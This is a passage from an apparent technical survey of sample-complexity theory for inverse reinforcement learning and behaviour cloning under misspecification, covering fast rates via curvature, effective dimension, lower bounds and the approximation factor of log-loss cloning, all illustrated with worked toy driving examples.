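$$L(\theta)=J^*(\theta)-\langle\theta,\phi^{\mathrm E}\rangle,\qquad \hat L(\theta)=J^*(\theta)-\langle\theta,\hat\phi\rangle.$$

The learner computes $J^*$ from the known environment, so it is the same function in both risks. Subtracting one from the other gives

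$$\hat L(\theta)=L(\theta)-\langle\theta,\Delta\rangle,\qquad \Delta=\hat\phi-\phi^{\mathrm E}.$$

Sampling error therefore adds a linear term to the risk without changing its curvature. If the swerve expert happens to go right on 55 of 100 trips and left on 45, then $\Delta=0.1$, and the learner minimises the true risk minus $0.1\,\theta$.

### The slow rate

Let $B_\theta$ be the cap on the length of $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$ minimise the empirical and population risks. Since $\hat L(\hat\theta)\le\hat L(\theta^*)$,

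$$L(\hat\theta)-L(\theta^*)\le\langle\hat\theta-\theta^*,\Delta\rangle\le 2B_\theta\|\Delta\|.$$

The average of $\|\Delta\|^2$ is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the expert's feature totals, so the expected excess risk is at most $2B_\theta\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n}$. For the swerve expert with $B_\theta=1$ and 100 trips, the bound is 0.2.

The argument's only assumptions about the expert are that its trajectories are independent and its features are bounded. The argument also works with $\beta=0$. Its weakness is that the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Statisticians call $1/\sqrt n$ the slow rate and $1/n$ the fast rate. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning had the slow rate, with a bound that grew with the square of the horizon.

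Without an entropy bonus, the excess risk can fall as slowly as $1/\sqrt n$. For example, a driver might go right on 55% of trips and left on 45%, while the learner sets $\beta=0$ and normalises $\theta$ to $+1$ or $-1$. The suboptimality risk is 0.9 at $\theta=1$ and 1.1 at $\theta=-1$, and the learner picks the direction that appears more often in the log. After $n=100$ trips it picks the wrong direction about 16% of the time, which adds 0.2 to its risk, so its expected excess risk is about 0.032. For larger $n$, if the driver goes right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt n}$, the chance of a wrong choice stays near 16% and a wrong choice adds $2/\sqrt n$, so the expected excess risk is about $0.32/\sqrt n$. A bound that holds for this learner with every such driver therefore cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

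The difficulty arises when two rewards that are far apart have almost the same risk, because a slight change in the risk then moves the learner from one to the other. Curvature in the risk prevents this by ensuring that only parameters near the best one have close to the lowest risk. *Beyond Least-Squares* (2019) lists several assumptions that researchers have used to get rates faster than $1/\sqrt n$, including strong convexity, conditions on the noise, and self-concordance, which limits how abruptly curvature changes. In inverse reinforcement learning, the entropy bonus supplies the curvature.

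### Why curvature gives the fast rate

Let $H(\theta)$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $J^*$, and let $H=H(\theta^*)$. In a deterministic environment, $H(\theta)$ is the covariance of the feature totals under the learner's policy $\pi_\theta$, divided by $\beta$. When transitions are random, $H(\theta)$ includes only the variation that comes from the choice of actions. In the swerve example with $\beta=1$, we have $\theta^*=0$ and $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is uniform, so $H$ is the variance of a uniform choice among $-1$, $0$ and $1$, which is $\tfrac23$.

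If the risk were exactly quadratic, a tilt of $\Delta$ would move the minimiser by $H^{-1}\Delta$ and raise the population risk by $\tfrac12\Delta^{\!\top}H^{-1}\Delta$. The excess risk shrinks like $1/n$ because it depends on the square of the sampling error. With 55 right swerves in 100, $\hat\theta$ is about 0.15 and the excess risk is about 0.0075.

The real risk is not quadratic. *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance* (Ostrovskii and Bach, 2018) gives a method for handling this when an estimator minimises an average loss, even if the model cannot reproduce the data. An earlier analysis by Bach had obtained only a slow rate for such models. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour adapt the method to the min-max risk. Their proof has four ingredients, none of which requires a reward that fits the expert.

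They begin with the optimality conditions for $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$. Neither risk can decrease when the learner moves from its minimiser towards any other allowed parameter, so

$$\langle\nabla L(\theta^*),\hat\theta-\theta^*\rangle\ge0,\qquad \langle\nabla\hat L(\hat\theta),\theta^*-\hat\theta\rangle\ge0.$$

Adding the two and substituting the definitions of the risks gives

$$\langle\hat\theta-\theta^*,\nabla J^*(\hat\theta)-\nabla J^*(\theta^*)\rangle\le\langle\hat\theta-\theta^*,\Delta\rangle.$$

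This step does not need an expert who is soft-optimal for $\theta^*$, because $\theta^*$ satisfies its condition by minimising the population risk. Such an expert's feature totals would match those of $\pi_{\theta^*}$, but the totals need not match here, since the inequality also holds when $\theta^*$ is at the edge of the allowed set.

Second, the proof requires the curvature matrix $H$ to have a positive smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_*$, so that the risk curves upwards in every direction. In textbook maximum likelihood, the curvature equals the covariance of the loss gradient, but that depends on a correct model. The proof doesn't use this equality. It treats the curvature, which comes from the learner's policy, separately from the noise, which comes from the expert.

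The third ingredient, pseudo-self-concordance, limits how quickly the curvature can change. With one parameter it reads

$$|J^{*\prime\prime\prime}(\theta)|\le\frac M\beta\,J^{*\prime\prime}(\theta),$$

where $M$ bounds the total by which a trajectory's actions raise or lower the expected features. If $B_\phi$ bounds the length of the feature totals, $M=2B_\phi$ is enough in a deterministic environment, and $M=2TB_\phi$ in general. In the swerve example, the second derivative is the variance of the action and the third derivative is its third central moment. The action is never more than 2 away from its mean, so the third moment is at most twice the variance, and $M=2$. Between $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$ the curvature can therefore fall by at most a factor of $e^2\approx7.4$. It actually falls from 0.667 to 0.424. All these averages are over the learner's policy, so a strange expert cannot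 spoil the inequality.

Two parameters in the allowed set are at most $2B_\theta$ apart, so the curvature varies between them by at most a factor of $e^S$, with $S=2MB_\theta/\beta$. Integrating along the line from $\theta^*$ to $\hat\theta$ gives

$$\frac{1}{C_S}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_H^2\le\langle\hat\theta-\theta^*,\nabla J^*(\hat\theta)-\nabla J^*(\theta^*)\rangle,\qquad C_S=\frac{S}{1-e^{-S}}\le 1+S,$$

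where $\|x\|_H^2=x^{\!\top}Hx$ measures distance by its effect on the risk. Together with the optimality conditions, this limits the parameter error to $C_S\|\Delta\|_{H^{-1}}$. The excess risk was at most $\langle\hat\theta-\theta^*,\Delta\rangle$, so

$$L(\hat\theta)-L(\theta^*)\le C_S\,\|\Delta\|_{H^{-1}}^2.$$

The slow-rate argument multiplied $\Delta$ by a constant bound on the parameter error. Here the parameter error is proportional to $\Delta$, so the product is of order $1/n$.

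It remains to bound $\Delta$. A vector version of Bernstein's inequality does this for averages of independent, bounded random vectors, and here it needs only the covariance of the expert's features and a limit on their size. Dividing by $\beta$ turns excess risk into excess KL divergence, by the identity already derived. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's divergence from the expert exceeds the misspecification floor by at most

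$$\frac{C_S}{\beta}\left(\frac{4d_*\log(2/\delta)}{n}+\frac{32B_\phi^2\log^2(2/\delta)}{\lambda_*n^2}\right),\qquad d_*=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma H^{-1}).$$

Fatemi and colleagues also guarantee a rate of $1/n$ in the noiseless case. Their rate relies on a true objective, which allows wrong candidates to be eliminated one by one. Here the rate comes from curvature instead, and it stays $1/n$ even when the minimum risk is above zero.

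### Effective dimension

The effective dimension $d_*$ measures how much the expert's features vary relative to how strongly the risk curves. *Confidence Sets under Generalized Self-Concordance* (2023) describes it as the finite-sample counterpart of the "sandwich" covariance $H^{-1}\Sigma H^{-1}$, which gives the large-sample spread of an estimator when the model is misspecified. If $\theta^*$ is not on the boundary of the allowed set, the expected excess risk approaches $d_*/(2n)$ as $n$ grows.

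Suppose the environment is deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for $\theta^*$. The expert and the learner's best policy then have the same feature covariance, so $\Sigma=\beta H$ and

$$d_*=\mathrm{tr}(\beta I)=\beta d.$$

The expected excess divergence is then $d/(2n)$, so each parameter costs $1/(2n)$.

For the swerve expert, $\Sigma=1$ because every action is $+1$ or $-1$, while $H=\tfrac23$. Hence

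$$d_*=\frac{1}{2/3}=1.5,$$

instead of the 1 that a well-specified problem would give. Misspecification makes the estimate 50% more expensive, because the expert swings between extremes more than the fitted policy does. The expected excess is about $0.75/n$. With 100 trips that is 0.0075, against a floor of 0.405.

Misspecification can also reduce the data needed to estimate the best-fitting parameter. A driver who always goes straight has $\Sigma=0$, so $d_*=0$. Every log gives $\hat\theta=0$ exactly, so a single trip is enough. The floor for this driver is $\log3\approx1.10$, much worse than for the swerve expert. Ostrovskii and Bach give a similar example, in which a learner fits the mean of a normal distribution with an assumed variance of 1. The effective dimension is then the true variance of the data, which can be any positive number.

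Random transitions increase $d_*$. Suppose that after each swerve a gust pushes the car one unit left or right with equal probability, and the feature is the sum of the swerve and the gust. The driver can't influence the gust, so the curvature remains $\tfrac23$, but the variance of the feature total rises from 1 to 2, which doubles $d_*$ to 3. The gust doesn't affect the likelihood loss, whose expected excess stays at $0.75/n$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show more generally that randomness in the environment adds to the excess of the min-max risk even when the expert is soft-optimal. The likelihood loss avoids this increase but may not be convex, so they leave open whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable under random transitions.

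### Guaranteed and actual error

For the swerve example with $\beta=1$ and $B_\theta=1$, the other constants are $B_\phi=1$, $M=2$, $S=4$ and $C_S\approx4.07$. At 95% confidence and $n=100$, the explicit bound is

$$4.07\,(0.221+0.065)\approx1.17.$$

Every parameter between $-1$ and $1$ has an excess risk of at most 0.309, so the guarantee at 100 trips rules out none of them. The guarantee first drops below 0.309 at about 320 trips. The table compares it with the slow-rate bound, using the same Bernstein inequality for both.

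| Trips | Expected excess | Slow-rate bound | Fast-rate bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0075 | 0.84 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.00075 | 0.20 | 0.093 |
| 10,000 | 0.000075 | 0.057 | 0.0090 |

Below about 190 trips, the slow-rate bound is smaller than the fast-rate bound. At 10,000 trips, the fast-rate bound is one sixth of the slow-rate bound, but still 120 times the expected excess.

About a factor of 4 in that gap comes from $C_S$, which allows for the worst change in curvature anywhere in the class. The remaining factor of 30 comes from the concentration inequality and the requirement of 95% confidence. That requirement alone does not justify a factor of 30, since with 100 trips a split of 60 to 40 or worse has a probability of about 6%, and the excess risk at 60 to 40 is only 0.031. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how many demonstrations to collect, but it is useful for showing how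 the error scales with $n$ and that misspecification does not change this scaling.

### Adding a feature

At 100 trips, the floor of 0.405 is more than fifty times the expected excess risk, so a better reward class would help the swerve learner much more than more data would. If the rewards are $\theta a+\kappa|a|$, with $\beta=1$ and the length of $(\theta,\kappa)$ capped at 3, the best fit is $\theta=0$, $\kappa=3$, and the fitted policy goes straight with probability 0.024.

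| | θa, cap 1 | θa + κ\|a\|, cap 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification floor | 0.405 | 0.025 |
| Smallest curvature | 0.667 | 0.024 |
| Effective dimension | 1.5 | 1.02 |
| Expected excess, 100 trips | 0.0075 | 0.0051 |
| Explicit bound, 100 trips | 1.17 | 46 |

The floor and the smallest curvature are nearly equal because both are approximately the probability that the fitted policy goes straight. With a cap of $B_\theta$, this probability is about $\tfrac12e^{-B_\theta}$. The floor is the fitted policy's divergence from an expert who never goes straight, and the smallest curvature, in the direction of $\kappa$, is the variance of $|a|$ under that policy. Raising the cap by 1 divides both by about $e$, so a better fit to this expert necessarily flattens the risk.

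The flatness makes the bound very loose because the second term, which contributes almost all of the 46, contains $1/\lambda_*$. If we add each floor to its bound, the larger class has the better guarantee only from about 1,200 trips onwards.

The learner itself does better with the larger class much sooner. The expert swerves on every trip, so the sample average of $|a|$ is always exactly 1, which leaves no noise for the flat direction to magnify. The effective dimension reflects this because it weighs each direction's curvature against the expert's variation in that direction. The formula $d_*/(2n)$ does not strictly apply here, because the best parameter lies at the edge of the allowed set. Expanding the risk along that edge gives an expected excess of about $0.51/n$, almost the same as the formula gives. The proof of the explicit bound still holds without changes, because its optimality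 conditions allow the best parameter to lie at the edge.

A new feature raises the expected excess risk when its value varies across the expert's choices. For the driver who goes left, straight and right with probabilities 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, $\theta a$ alone gives a floor of 0.150 and an expected excess of about $0.675/n$. Adding $|a|$ removes the floor and raises the excess to about $1/n$. At 100 trips, the excess rises by about 0.003 while the floor falls by 0.150. For a driver who picks all three actions equally often, $\theta a$ already fits perfectly, so adding $|a|$ doubles the excess from $0.5/n$ to $1/n$ without lowering the floor. More generally, while $n$ is large enough for these formulas to hold, a feature is worth adding if it lowers the floor by more than it raises $d_*/(2\beta n)$. A single good feature easily meets this condition, but adding a thousand speculative ones may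 raise the excess by more than it lowers the floor.

### The lower bound

Could a cleverer estimator beat $1/n$? Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it could not in the well-specified deterministic case, apart from logarithmic factors. Fix any parameter $\theta_0$ and any neighbourhood of it, however small. For large enough $n$ and every estimator, some parameter $\theta^{\mathrm E}$ in the neighbourhood has the property that, when the expert is soft-optimal for it,

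$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^{\mathrm E}\|_{H(\theta^{\mathrm E})}^2\ge c\,\frac{\beta d}{n}$$

with probability at least one half. Even a learner that knows the expert's reward almost exactly faces this limit.

The proof places at least $8^d$ parameters in the neighbourhood. They are far enough apart that an estimator more accurate than the bound allows could identify the true one, but so close together that $n$ trajectories do not carry enough information to do so. The lower bound settles the rate, but its constant $c$, about 0.00014, is too small to give much indication of the size of the error. For one parameter and 100 trips at $\beta=1$, the bound rules out a squared error below 0.0000014, whereas the usual estimator's squared error averages about 0.01.

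The lower bound matches the upper bound only where $d_*=\beta d$. With random transitions, $d_*$ can exceed $\beta d$, and the two bounds then differ. The lower bound also applies only to experts who fit the class, so it does not establish that $d_*/n$ is the best possible rate for a particular misspecified expert. For example, the error can be zero for the driver who always goes straight.

### Small entropy weights

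The fast-rate bound assumes a fixed $\beta$. Since only $\theta/\beta$ affects the policy, a cap of 1 with $\beta=0.1$ allows the same policies as a cap of 10 with $\beta=1$. The swerve learner's expected excess divergence is $0.75/n$ in either case, because its best parameter is still zero. But the explicit bound at 100 trips rises from 1.17 to about 11.5, since $C_S$ must cover a much wider range of policies.

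The difficulty affects actual learners, not just the proof, when the best-fitting policy is nearly deterministic. An expert who is soft-optimal for $\theta=1$ at $\beta=0.1$ goes right on 99.995% of trips, so in a log of 100 trips the expert almost certainly goes right every time. The empirical risk then keeps falling as $\theta$ grows, and a learner that caps $\theta$ at 2 returns $\hat\theta=2$, twice the true value. The excess divergence is only 0.0004, because both policies nearly always go right. Only a trip on which the expert doesn't go right could reveal how strong the preference is, and the first such trip takes about 22,000 trips on average to appear.

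Logistic regression, which is likelihood fitting with one decision and two actions, has a known limit of this kind. Ostrovskii and Bach cite a result that, with features of size $R$ and parameters of length up to $D$, no algorithm that returns a member of the class can guarantee an excess risk below order $\sqrt{RD/n}$ for every data distribution until $n$ exceeds roughly $e^{RD}$. With an entropy weight, the corresponding exponent is $B_\phi B_\theta/\beta$, so $\beta=0.1$ with both caps at 1 gives a threshold of roughly $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$. The result doesn't apply directly to the min-max learner, which is given the distribution of starting states, but it is a reason not to expect the $1/n$ rate at ordinary sample sizes when $\beta$ is very small. *Beyond Least-Squares* notes that algorithms that may return predictors outside the class can avoid the exponential factor.

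### Flat directions and the minimum sample size

If some change in $\theta$ never affects the policy, the curvature in that direction is zero and the assumption $\lambda_*>0$ fails. This happens when two features are copies of each other, or when a combination of features amounts to potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the flat directions are the same at every $\theta$, so a single projection, like the earlier one for trivial rewards, removes them. $\lambda_*$ then becomes the smallest positive eigenvalue. Projection does not help with a direction that is almost flat, such as $|a|$ under a large cap.

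The theorem also has a local version, which removes the dependence on the cap. Once $\Delta$ is small enough to guarantee that $\hat\theta$ lies close to $\theta^*$, the curvature between them changes by at most a factor of $e$, and $C_S$ shrinks to 1.58. At 1,000 trips this lowers the swerve bound from 0.093 to 0.036. But the local version holds only above a minimum sample size, which grows like $M^2d_*/(\beta^2\lambda_*)$. With the explicit constants from the proof, the minimum is about 665 trips for the swerve example and about 12,800 for the class with $|a|$. Solving the underlying inequality directly, instead of splitting it into two simpler conditions, reduces the minimum for the swerve example to about 290.

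A learner cannot check this condition, because $d_*$ and $\lambda_*$ depend on the expert's unknown behaviour. But the min-max learner has an advantage over ordinary logistic regression, where the curvature must also be estimated from the sample. It can compute the curvature at every $\theta$ from the environment, so only the point $\theta^*$ at which to evaluate it is uncertain.

Experiments suggest that such minimum sizes are larger than necessary. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the fast-rate argument to a learner that chooses the environment for each new demonstration. Its theory requires a warm-up phase, in which the learner cycles through all the environments before using its own estimates to choose. The required length cannot be computed, so the experiments use a third of the demonstration budget. In 100 random mazes, a version with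 no warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that plain cycling reached with 100, and the version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. The experts in these tests were soft-optimal for a reward in the class, so the results do not show whether a short warm-up is also safe under misspecification. For that case, the paper's theory adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

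### Richer rewards and dependent demonstrations

When the reward is linear in $\theta$, the sampling error is a simple tilt and the min-max risk is convex in the parameters. Both properties generally fail if a neural network computes the reward. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, replace linearity with a penalty on the squared reward, averaged over the expert's and the learner's behaviour. The penalty supplies curvature for any convex class of rewards whose complexity they can control. Their algorithm is not given the transition law and learns by acting in the environment. With $N$ expert trajectories and $K$ practice episodes, its error is of order $1/N+1/K$ up to logarithmic factors, even when the expert's policy is stochastic.

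That error is for the penalised problem, though, and the penalty moves the optimum. For the driver who goes right on 80% of trips and left on 20%, the unpenalised fit at $\beta=1$ was $\theta^*\approx1.06$, with an average action of 0.6. With a penalty weight of 1, split equally between expert and learner, the optimum falls to about 0.40 and the policy's average action to 0.26. The learner converges quickly, but to a policy that matches the driver less closely than the unpenalised fit does. A weaker penalty brings the optimal policy closer to the driver's, but also reduces the curvature that the rate depends on.

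Independence between demonstrations matters only in the last step of the proof, the bound on $\Delta$. Suppose a driver repeats the previous trip's swerve with probability 0.9. Left and right still each account for half of all trips in the long run, but successive trips have a correlation of 0.8. In a long log this multiplies the variance of the average action by

$$\frac{1+0.8}{1-0.8}=9,$$

so the expected excess is about $6.75/n$ instead of $0.75/n$. The rate survives, but the log is worth only a ninth as many independent trips.

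*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* allows more general dependence in the data. It bounds the policy's excess KL divergence when the whole data set is one long run of a Markov chain, and proves a lower bound under the same kind of sampling. It assumes that the expert is soft-optimal for some reward, but the reward need not be linear in given features.

Results of this kind hold only if the dependence fades over time. Suppose instead that a coin toss before recording begins decides which of two drivers makes every trip, one who always goes left or one who always goes right. The average action in the log is then $-1$ or $+1$, while its expected value before the toss is 0. With a cap of 1, the learner returns $\hat\theta=-1$ or $\hat\theta=1$, and its excess risk relative to the pair of drivers stays at 0.309 however long the log is.

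## Behaviour cloning when the expert lies outside the policy class

The fast rate for the min-max risk applies only to the excess over the misspecification floor, so it holds whether or not some reward makes the expert optimal. The theory of behaviour cloning began with the easier case, in which the policy class contains the expert.

### When the class contains the expert

Foster and colleagues analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss over a finite policy class $\Pi$. The expert can be any member of the class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

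$$D_{\mathrm H}^2\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^{\mathrm E}},\mathbb P^{\hat\pi}\big)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the right side is 0.020, whether a trip contains one decision or a thousand.

The proof starts from the fact that minimising the logarithmic loss selects the policy under which the whole record is most probable. The record is therefore at least as probable under $\hat\pi$ as under the expert. For any candidate $\pi$, the expected value of $\sqrt{\mathbb P^{\pi}(\tau)/\mathbb P^{\pi^{\mathrm E}}(\tau)}$ on the expert's trips is $1-\tfrac12D_{\mathrm H}^2$, so the expected product over $n$ independent trips is at most $e^{-nD_{\mathrm H}^2/2}$. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the record is at least as probable under $\pi$ as under the expert is also at most $e^{-nD_{\mathrm H}^2/2}$. Adding these chances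 over all candidates that violate the bound gives at most $\delta$.

The horizon $T$ does not appear in the bound because the argument compares whole trajectories. Older analyses counted wrong actions per step, then multiplied by $T$ because one early mistake can lead to errors at every later step. Foster and colleagues instead consider the probability that the learner and expert disagree at least once on a trajectory. This probability is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. Reaching unfamiliar states after a mistake does not increase it, since the trajectory already counts as a disagreement. If the expert is deterministic, the probability is at most $4D_{\mathrm H}^2$, so the performance gap is at most $4R\,D_{\mathrm H}^2$ when a trajectory's total reward lies between 0 and $R$.

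The bound can still depend on the horizon through the size of the policy class. With 100 states and three actions, there are $3^{100}$ deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, and the bound for 10,000 trips is 0.023. If the policy may use a different rule at each of 50 steps, the logarithm of the class size is 50 times as large and the bound rises to 1.10. Most practical systems share one set of parameters across steps.

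Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on the Atari game BeamRider. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded its behaviour at several horizons and cloned it from varying numbers of trajectories. With reward rescaled so that its range did not grow with the horizon, the performance gap did not depend on the horizon in Walker2d and shrank slightly as the horizon grew in BeamRider. The experiments did not vary how well the policy class fitted the expert.

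### The approximation factor

If the expert is outside the class, the proof fails at its first step, because the record may be less probable under $\hat\pi$ than under the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues ask instead for a guarantee of the form

$$D_{\mathrm H}^2\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^{\mathrm E}},\mathbb P^{\hat\pi}\big)\le C\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_{\mathrm H}^2\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^{\mathrm E}},\mathbb P^{\pi}\big)+\varepsilon_n,$$

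where $\varepsilon_n$ vanishes as demonstrations accumulate. The minimum is the misspecification floor in squared Hellinger distance, and $C$ is the approximation factor. Since the distance never exceeds 2, a guarantee with $C=100$ is informative only if the floor is below 0.02.

For the logarithmic loss, no finite $C$ works in general. Suppose a driver goes straight on one trip in 1,000 and otherwise swerves left or right equally often. The class contains only the uniform policy and a coin-toss policy, which chooses left or right with equal probability. The coin-toss policy's squared Hellinger distance from the driver is 0.001, and the uniform policy's is 0.331. But the first recorded straight trip gives the coin-toss policy infinite loss, so the learner returns the uniform policy, whose squared distance is about 330 times as large. This ratio grows without bound as straight trips become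 rarer.

Keeping probabilities away from zero makes $C$ finite, but $C$ then grows with the horizon. For example, suppose a road has $T$ obstacles. In clear weather, the expert tosses a coin to choose left or right at each one. In fog, which affects 1% of trips, the expert always goes right. Policy A copies the expert in clear weather but goes right 10% of the time in fog. Policy B copies the expert in fog but goes right 60% of the time in clear weather.

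| Obstacles | KL, A | KL, B | Squared Hellinger, A | Squared Hellinger, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 2.02 | 0.020 | 0.79 |

With enough data, a learner that minimises logarithmic loss chooses B at every length, because B has the lower KL divergence from the expert. But at 100 obstacles, B is 39 times as far from the expert as A in squared Hellinger distance. A is completely wrong on foggy trips, which are 1% of the total, so its Hellinger distance stops growing as trips get longer. B's small error affects nearly every trip and accumulates along it.

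Let $W$ be the largest ratio, at any step, between the expert's probability of an action and a candidate's. In the fog example $W=10$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that cloning with logarithmic loss achieves a factor of order

$$C\approx\frac{T\log W}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. They also show that this method cannot avoid the growth with $T\log W$, even with unlimited data. It can avoid the unusual $1/\delta$ only if the statistical error grows with the horizon.

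The $1/\delta$ comes from rare trips with very large losses. Suppose there are 100 obstacles and fog affects only one trip in 10,000. A then has the lower KL divergence, so the learner would choose A given unlimited data. A log of 100 trips has a 1% chance of including a foggy trip. That trip's loss is 230 higher under A than under B, while the total loss on the 99 clear trips is only about 202 lower under A on average. One foggy trip is therefore usually enough to make the learner choose B, whose squared distance is 0.80, compared with a floor of 0.0002.

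### Limiting the influence of a single trip

Rohatgi and colleagues show that enough information is present in the demonstrations to avoid all this. They adapt the ρ-estimator, a method that Baraud, Birgé and Sart developed in statistics. It compares candidates in pairs and returns

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n}g\!\left(\frac{\mathbb P^{\pi}(\tau^i)}{\mathbb P^{\pi'}(\tau^i)}\right),\qquad g(x)=\frac{1-\sqrt x}{1+\sqrt x}.$$

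Replacing $g(x)$ with $-\log x$ would give ordinary cloning. But $g$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$, so no trip can outweigh more than a few others. In the original fog example with 100 obstacles, each clear trip counts about 0.4 in favour of A on average, and each foggy trip counts at most 1 against it. Since 99% of trips are clear, the method chooses A.

The resulting guarantee has a constant $C$ that does not depend on the horizon, the ratio $W$ or the required confidence, and the statistical error is still of order $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The method is computationally difficult because the function $g$ acts on the probability ratio for a whole trip, which does not split into a sum over steps, and because the learner has to solve a minimisation and a maximisation together.

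A method that needs less computation uses the ρ-estimator only to choose among a few policies. The learner splits the demonstrations into two halves, divides the first half into parts, clones a policy from each part, and uses the second half to compare the policies. This removes the $1/\delta$ and leaves a factor of order $T\log W$. If the learner also sees the probability the expert gave to each recorded action, as it can when a small language model imitates a larger one, it can mix a tiny share of those probabilities into every candidate. No candidate then gives near-zero probability to an action the expert took, and $\log W$ becomes $\log(Tn)$, though the factor $T$ remains.

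### Why step-by-step learning costs a factor of T

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the factor $T$ is inherent in any method that chooses the policy one step at a time. This holds even if the learner knows the environment and the expert's policy up to the current step exactly, so more data would not remove the factor. There is a class, with a separate set of policies for each step, for which every such learner has $C$ of order at least $T$ against some expert. When steps share no parameters, the result covers every loss that is a sum of per-step terms, including the logarithmic loss. It also covers some interactive methods that query the expert.

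The proof embeds a "consistency game" in the learning problem. A simplified game shows how a learner that commits too early can lose a factor of $T$. Suppose there are $2^T$ equally likely types of road. At each step the learner must get exactly one type wrong, and it chooses that type from a shortlist. The first shortlist contains every type, and each later one keeps a random half of the one before. The learner sees each shortlist only when it reaches that step.

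A policy chosen with hindsight can make all its errors on one type that stays on the list to the end. A learner without hindsight finds half the time that its chosen type has dropped off the list, and must then make an error on another. By the end it has made errors on $(T+1)/2$ types on average. If a single error makes a trip impossible under the expert, squared Hellinger distance counts each of these types once, however many errors the learner makes on it. The learner's squared Hellinger distance from the expert is therefore, on average, $(T+1)/2$ times that of the policy chosen with hindsight.

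In the theorem, as in this game, the floor is of order $2^{-T}$. At 30 steps that is about one in a billion, so even 30 times the floor is negligible. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave a stronger construction as an open problem. The fog example has a substantial floor, but it applies only to the logarithmic loss, not to every step-by-step method.

### What efficient algorithms can achieve

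A learner that treats whole trips at once could in principle avoid the factor $T$ and still run quickly. To examine this, Rohatgi and colleagues study autoregressive linear models, in which

$$\pi_\theta(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\propto\exp\langle\theta,\phi(x,a_1,\dots,a_t)\rangle.$$

Here $x$ is a context, such as a prompt, and the features $\phi$ are fixed. Language models usually choose each token in a similar way, but they also learn the features. If the class contains the expert, gradient ascent on the likelihood is efficient and the squared Hellinger distance falls as $d/n$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features.

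Under misspecification, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than roughly

$$e^{(\log T)^{1-c}}$$

for any fixed $c>0$, when $d$ is at least as large as $T$. The result assumes that learning parities with noise is hard. In that problem, one sees random strings of bits, each with a label that usually gives the parity of some hidden subset of the bits, and has to detect the pattern. Cryptographers already rely on its difficulty. The theorem also covers improper learners, which may return a policy outside the class, but not learners that see the expert's action probabilities.

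The theorem rules out an efficient learner with a constant factor, but the expression above grows more slowly than any power of $T$, so a factor of $\sqrt T$, for example, or one that grows as a power of $d$ remains possible. For two actions and bounded parameters, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that uses a relaxed ρ-estimator to learn the joint distribution of $K$ consecutive actions at a time. Its factor is of order $T/K$, and its running time is polynomial for any fixed $K$. With $K=T^{1/3}$, the factor falls to order $T^{2/3}$, but the running time grows roughly as $e^{T^{2/3}}$, which is less than exponential in $T$.

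### The same learner measured in KL divergence

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion about the same method. They measure both the floor and the learner's error by the KL divergence between trajectory laws. Suppose that the log-ratio of the expert's probability to a candidate's is at most $G$ at every step, and that each step has its own policy from a finite set $\Pi_0$. For any $\varepsilon>0$, cloning with logarithmic loss then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

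$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^{\mathrm E}},\mathbb P^{\hat\pi}\big)\lesssim(1+\varepsilon)\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^{\mathrm E}},\mathbb P^{\pi}\big)+\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{(TG+1)\log(T|\Pi_0|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a universal constant. The floor's multiplier does not grow with the horizon. If all steps share one policy from $\Pi_0$, the bound is the same without the extra $T$ inside the logarithm.

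In the shortlist game, committing early does not increase the KL divergence, because KL divergence is an exact sum over steps. Suppose each error gives the expert's action a probability of one tenth, which adds $\log 10$ to the loss on that type. The policy chosen with hindsight makes one such error per step, always on the same type. The learner also makes one per step, but on different types, so the two KL divergences are equal.

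Xu and colleagues also prove that no learner restricted to the class can always achieve a factor of exactly 1 with an error term that falls as $1/n$. Suppose the class has two policies, one that goes right 75% of the time and one that goes right 25% of the time, and the expert goes right with probability either $\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{10\sqrt n}$ or $\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{10\sqrt n}$. After $n$ trips, no learner can reliably tell which of the two experts it has observed, so for one of them it picks the worse policy with probability at least one third. This mistake adds about $0.22/\sqrt n$ to the KL divergence. If the expert repeats the first swerve at $T$ obstacles, the mistake adds $T$ times as much, but the repeated swerves give the learner no further evidence about which expert it has observed.

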